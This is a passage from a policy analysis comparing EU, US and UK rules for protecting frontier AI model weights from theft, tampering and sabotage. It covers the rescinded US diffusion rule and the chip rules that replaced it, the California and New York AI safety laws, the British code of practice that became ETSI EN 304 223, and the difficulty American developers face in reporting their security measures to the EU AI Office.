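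Iran's threat has not worked very well. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Iran may be too weak to make the threat convincing, and the United States or China might make a more convincing one. But the reaction fits the objection that threatened states adapt.

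Spreading chips across several sites to survive bombing may make a developer's model weights easier to steal. The developer has more entrances to guard and more long-distance links to protect, and the SL5 standard expresses uncertainty about whether anyone could secure such links against a state.

If vulnerability to sabotage keeps the peace, as the theory holds, governments would have to see a data centre that no rival can disrupt as destabilising, even when it belongs to one of their own companies. Yet resisting sabotage is one of the aims of SL5. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want weights kept from terrorists and criminals, so they are not arguing for weak security in general. But it would be hard to build a site that stops criminals and still leaves a way in for a rival state, and a European operator subject to NIS2 could hardly leave that way open on purpose.

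## American and British rules

European law on AI security mostly puts duties on whoever holds a model. In January 2025 the United States instead issued a rule making model weights a controlled export, as advanced chips already were. Companies never had to comply with that rule, and American developers are now bound mainly by state laws, government contracts and their own promises. Britain chose a voluntary code, which has since become a European standard.

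### Model weights as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, set out a control on model weights in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks, but could also do a lot of good if held by vetted organisations that kept them secure. It was the first American export control of this kind, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

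The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, an exemption much like the one in the EU code.

A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, except to recipients based in 18 allied countries. These included Britain, Canada, Japan and ten EU members, among them France, Germany and the Netherlands. The other 17 EU members, such as Austria, Poland and Portugal, were not on the list. An American developer could have sent its weights to a German company without a licence but not to a Polish one, although both are in the EU's single market. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

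American and allied companies could also keep weights in other parts of the world if they met security conditions. This was probably the most useful part of the rule for preventing theft. Licensing does not stop thieves directly, but developers needed a licence to serve customers from a data centre abroad, and the government could require good security in return.

The rule would also have helped prosecutors. Deliberately exporting a controlled item without a licence carries up to 20 years in prison in the United States. If an engineer had taken listed weights to China, prosecutors would not have had to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the engineer meant to benefit the Chinese state, the point on which the espionage case against Linwei Ding failed.

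A threshold measured in operations becomes outdated as training methods improve, though. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then after about 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power. The rule would not cover the new model, although losing it would be just as dangerous.

### What replaced the diffusion rule

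The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. According to Steptoe, the administration claimed the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that industry and allied governments had also protested. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but did not formally remove most of it, including the entry for model weights, until 19 November 2026.

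The rule that removed the old entry for model weights also requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the diffusion rule had presumed that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled weights, which in effect kept cloud companies from renting out chips for Chinese AI development. The new rule serves the same purpose by controlling chips instead of weights, but it does not replace the security conditions for weights stored abroad.

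The new rule abolishes the country tiers, so all EU members are now treated alike. It adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips for five countries, none of them in the EU (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule does not stop data centres in allied countries from buying American chips, but they have to look closely at their customers. If a data centre in Frankfurt refuses to give its chip supplier enough information about those customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

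The rule may not survive in its present form. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. American policy has also moved in both directions within a year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell certain chips to China itself.

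Even a permanent control on weights would have had little effect on ordinary customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. On that view, letting someone in Paris query a model in Virginia is not an export, but sending a copy of the weights to a server in Paris is.

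The Commerce Department can still restrict individual models without a general entry, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. This is faster than writing an industry-wide rule, but it gives developers no security standard to meet in advance.

### The EU's own export law

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sending a file out of the EU electronically counts as an export under the regulation, so it could apply to model weights. But its control list has had no entry like the American one, so a French developer could normally sell a copy of its closed weights to a buyer outside the EU without a licence.

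As an exception, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The military exception mostly covers items that become part of weapons or help make them. A model used to design missiles might qualify, but one used by a spy agency to read intercepted messages probably would not.

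A member state can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security. If France put the most capable closed weights on its national list, other member states could require licences for them too. But the regulation governs where exporters send items and has no rules on how developers should protect weights that stay in Europe.

### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law on the security of model weights, so some states have started to write their own. California and New York have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

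California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must each publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

This covers tampering with finished weights, for which the EU code has only general controls. It also applies before a model is on the market, when the AI Act may not yet protect it. "Unreleased weights" probably includes those of a model that customers can use but not download.

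But California doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer could comply with this part of the law by describing defences that would stop only amateurs, then following that description. The law doesn't require an outside audit either. The developer has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against those risks. It may leave out details to protect trade secrets, its own security or national security.

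The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. It may worry more about bad publicity and about reports from its own staff, because the law protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

The reporting duty has a bigger gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading. A report made only after someone was hurt would be of little use as a warning.

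New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to report stolen weights if the theft clearly raised the risk of serious harm, even before anyone was hurt. That was the better test for theft, because officials could have acted in time to limit the damage.

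The states might lose this role, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

### Defence contracts and the White House accord

The federal government can demand more from companies that want to sell to it. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to include the framework in its contracts. The framework must cover insider threats, suppliers, tampering and theft. A contractor that breaks these terms can lose the contract, which may matter more than a state fine. But the duties depend on what the Pentagon buys, so a developer can avoid them by turning down military work.

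On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

An external audit would go beyond what California requires, but its value will depend on what the auditor examines. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures would repeat what Anthropic's certificates already cover. A team that spent three months trying to steal the model weights, with a budget comparable to a crime syndicate's, would learn much more.

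### The British code

The British government published the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code is meant for the few companies that build leading models and for a much wider group, including, for example, a hospital with an appointment chatbot. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff about threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; keep humans responsible |
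| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test the system |
| Deployment | Inform users and the people affected |
| Maintenance | Provide security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely |

The code places most of the duties on developers, system operators (the organisations that run an AI system) and data custodians (who decide how data may be used). One company can have several of these roles. The code also describes end-users and "affected entities", mainly so that the other groups inform and protect them.

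The code covers theft only briefly. Developers must "put proportionate protections in place" if training data or model weights could be confidential. The code does not explain what is proportionate or describe any class of attacker. In one passage, operators consider cost and "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing their controls, but not the harm to other people if someone misused a stolen model.

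It is more useful on distillation and tampering. Developers who offer a programming interface must limit attacks through it, for example by restricting how often customers can query the model. They must also publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they pass on, so recipients can check that nobody has swapped or changed them.

The code also requires developers to record where they got public training data and how they used it, on the grounds that they will often discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. For a web page, the record should include the address and the time of collection. The EU code requires a check for tampering but does not describe such records.

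The code is voluntary, so even its requirements, marked by "shall", bind only companies that claim to follow it. Provisions marked by "should" are recommendations, including the use of independent security testers. No regulator checks compliance, and there is no penalty for breaking the code.

### Why Britain kept it voluntary

The government consulted on a draft in 2024 and received 123 responses. In the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), it reports that 80 per cent of those who answered the question supported a voluntary code followed by an international standard. Some respondents wanted mandatory requirements, but the government kept its plan because so many others supported it. That is a weak argument, because many responses came from trade bodies and companies, which would have had to comply, and because the main question did not offer a mandatory code as an alternative.

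The draft code covered almost every use of AI, and some of its wording would be hard to enforce. Only 45 per cent of respondents thought it was detailed enough, and many asked for guidance. The government commissioned a separate implementation guide but kept the code itself general to avoid being prescriptive.

In the same document, ministers promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful systems. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill to impose them. Britain therefore still has only the code and the companies' own commitments to govern the developers whose weights are most valuable to steal.

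### From a British code to a European standard

The British government took its text to ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies that the EU recognises. ETSI's members include companies, universities and governments from more than 60 countries, so Britain could take part despite having left the EU. The government liked that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast.

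ETSI standardised the text quickly, publishing it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January 2026. It keeps the 13 principles and covers systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard was still unfinished then, but ETSI had an easier task because it started with a finished text that had already been through a public consultation.

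ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries when turning the specification into a European Standard, according to *A world first* (2026). These bodies also have to adopt the standard. The draft timetable, included in the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), gives them nine months after publication to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia had done so by 7 January.

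A text that officials wrote in London is therefore now a national standard in EU countries. A Slovenian hospital can require it in a contract with a software supplier, and the supplier can pass the same terms on to the company that provides its model. The code itself recommends that organisations make sure their outside providers follow it. In a trade secrets case, a developer might cite the standard as evidence that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. A companion ETSI document explains to auditors how to assess compliance.

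The standard has less legal status under the AI Act than ETSI's publicity might suggest. ETSI says it brings "alignment with European legislation" and supports the Act's cybersecurity provisions, especially for high-risk systems. But only a company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the Act, and the Estonian listing for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) shows no linked directive or regulation.

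The ETSI standard may still influence how companies comply. The duties for the first high-risk systems begin in December 2027, and companies preparing now need something to work from. ETSI also involved the experts who are writing the AI Act's own standards, so those may include some of the British approach too. That would probably be an improvement for recruitment tools and chatbots. For the weights of a leading model, however, "proportionate protections" is much vaguer than Appendix 4 of the EU code, and the AI Office should not accept the standard as a substitute.

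### Joint guidance from cyber agencies

The British code and the ETSI standard also draw on advice that allied cyber agencies have published together. The advice is not binding, but the agencies see more attacks than most companies do.

| Guidance | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (November 2023) | Agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States and including Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Poland | Secure design, development, deployment and operation |
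| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) | United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain | Running AI systems, including protection of weights |
| *AI Data Security* (May 2025) | United States, Australia, New Zealand, Britain | Poisoned, altered and outdated data |

The 2024 guidance is the most specific about theft. It advises organisations to isolate the storage of weights as far as possible, for instance in a highly restricted part of the network or in special secure hardware. It also recommends making the interfaces to the weights harder to misuse and guarding against attackers who read a machine's stray signals. These measures are closer to RAND's higher levels than anything in the British code, but the guidance is for organisations that run a model, including models built by others.

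The 2025 guidance recommends records of where data came from, fingerprints to detect changes and digital signatures.

Only the first document has signatories from the EU. The other two come from members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A European developer can read the published advice but may not get the private warnings that these agencies give to companies in their own countries.

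### The three approaches compared

| | European Union | United States (California and New York) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules protect | The most capable models and their infrastructure | Unreleased weights of the largest models | AI systems in general, including confidential weights |
| Attackers | At least ten-person professional groups and insiders | Insiders and outsiders, with no level of skill or money | None by class, only types of attack |
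| Binding? | The AI Act is, the code is voluntary | Yes, but each developer writes its own framework | No |
| Outside verification | The AI Office can evaluate a model; regular outside security reviews only where the company lacks expertise | No required audit | Independent testers recommended |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None |

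The European rules on theft are the strictest as written, mainly because they set a minimum level of attacker that developers must defend against and a fine big enough to matter to a large company. American state laws are stronger on unreleased models. British rules cover the most organisations but require the least of a leading developer.

None of the rules in the table requires a developer to show an outsider that a capable attacker would fail. The rules differ a good deal in what companies must write down, but in all three places the public mostly has to trust the company's own account of its defences.

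### Reporting American security to Brussels

An American developer that sells its model in Europe has to describe its defences to the AI Office, but American law may forbid it to reveal some of them. The EU code lets it leave out what national security law requires it to withhold. This exception should rarely apply to basic controls. No secrecy law stops a company from telling the AI Office that it uses hardware keys or requires two people to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic publishes this information about its own controls on its website.

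Classified warnings are harder to handle. If an American agency tells a developer that a particular foreign service is trying to steal its weights, the developer should include state attackers in its Security Goal under the EU code, but it can't tell the AI Office why. It can set the higher goal without giving the reason. The AI Office then has less information about the threat but can still judge whether the defences match the goal.

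If the defence itself is classified, this doesn't work, because the AI Office could not tell whether a gap in the report meant that the government had provided protection or that the company had neglected it. A company with weak security would also have a reason to hint at secret government help. The AI Office could reasonably ask the company which law applies and to which part of the report, since the company could answer both questions without revealing the measure.

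Contracts are another difficulty, because the code's exception is for national security laws. A contractual promise of confidentiality to the Pentagon might not qualify unless it has a basis in law. A developer should resolve this before signing, for example by securing permission to share a general description with European regulators.

The conflict would be most serious if the Commission asked for access to the weights during an evaluation. Sending them to Brussels would be an export. No general rule has required a licence for that since November 2026, but an order on a particular model, like the one for Mythos and Fable, still could. The developer might then risk a European fine for refusing or an American prosecution for complying. Inviting the evaluators to California may not help, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States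 as an export. Testing the model through an ordinary interface would usually avoid the problem, if BIS kept to its view that remote use is not an export.

A 2007 agreement allows the United States and the EU to exchange classified information and requires them to protect what they receive. Under it, the US government could confirm directly to cleared EU officials that a secret defence exists and works. The developer cannot send the information itself, so it would depend on its own government's willingness to help a foreign regulator.
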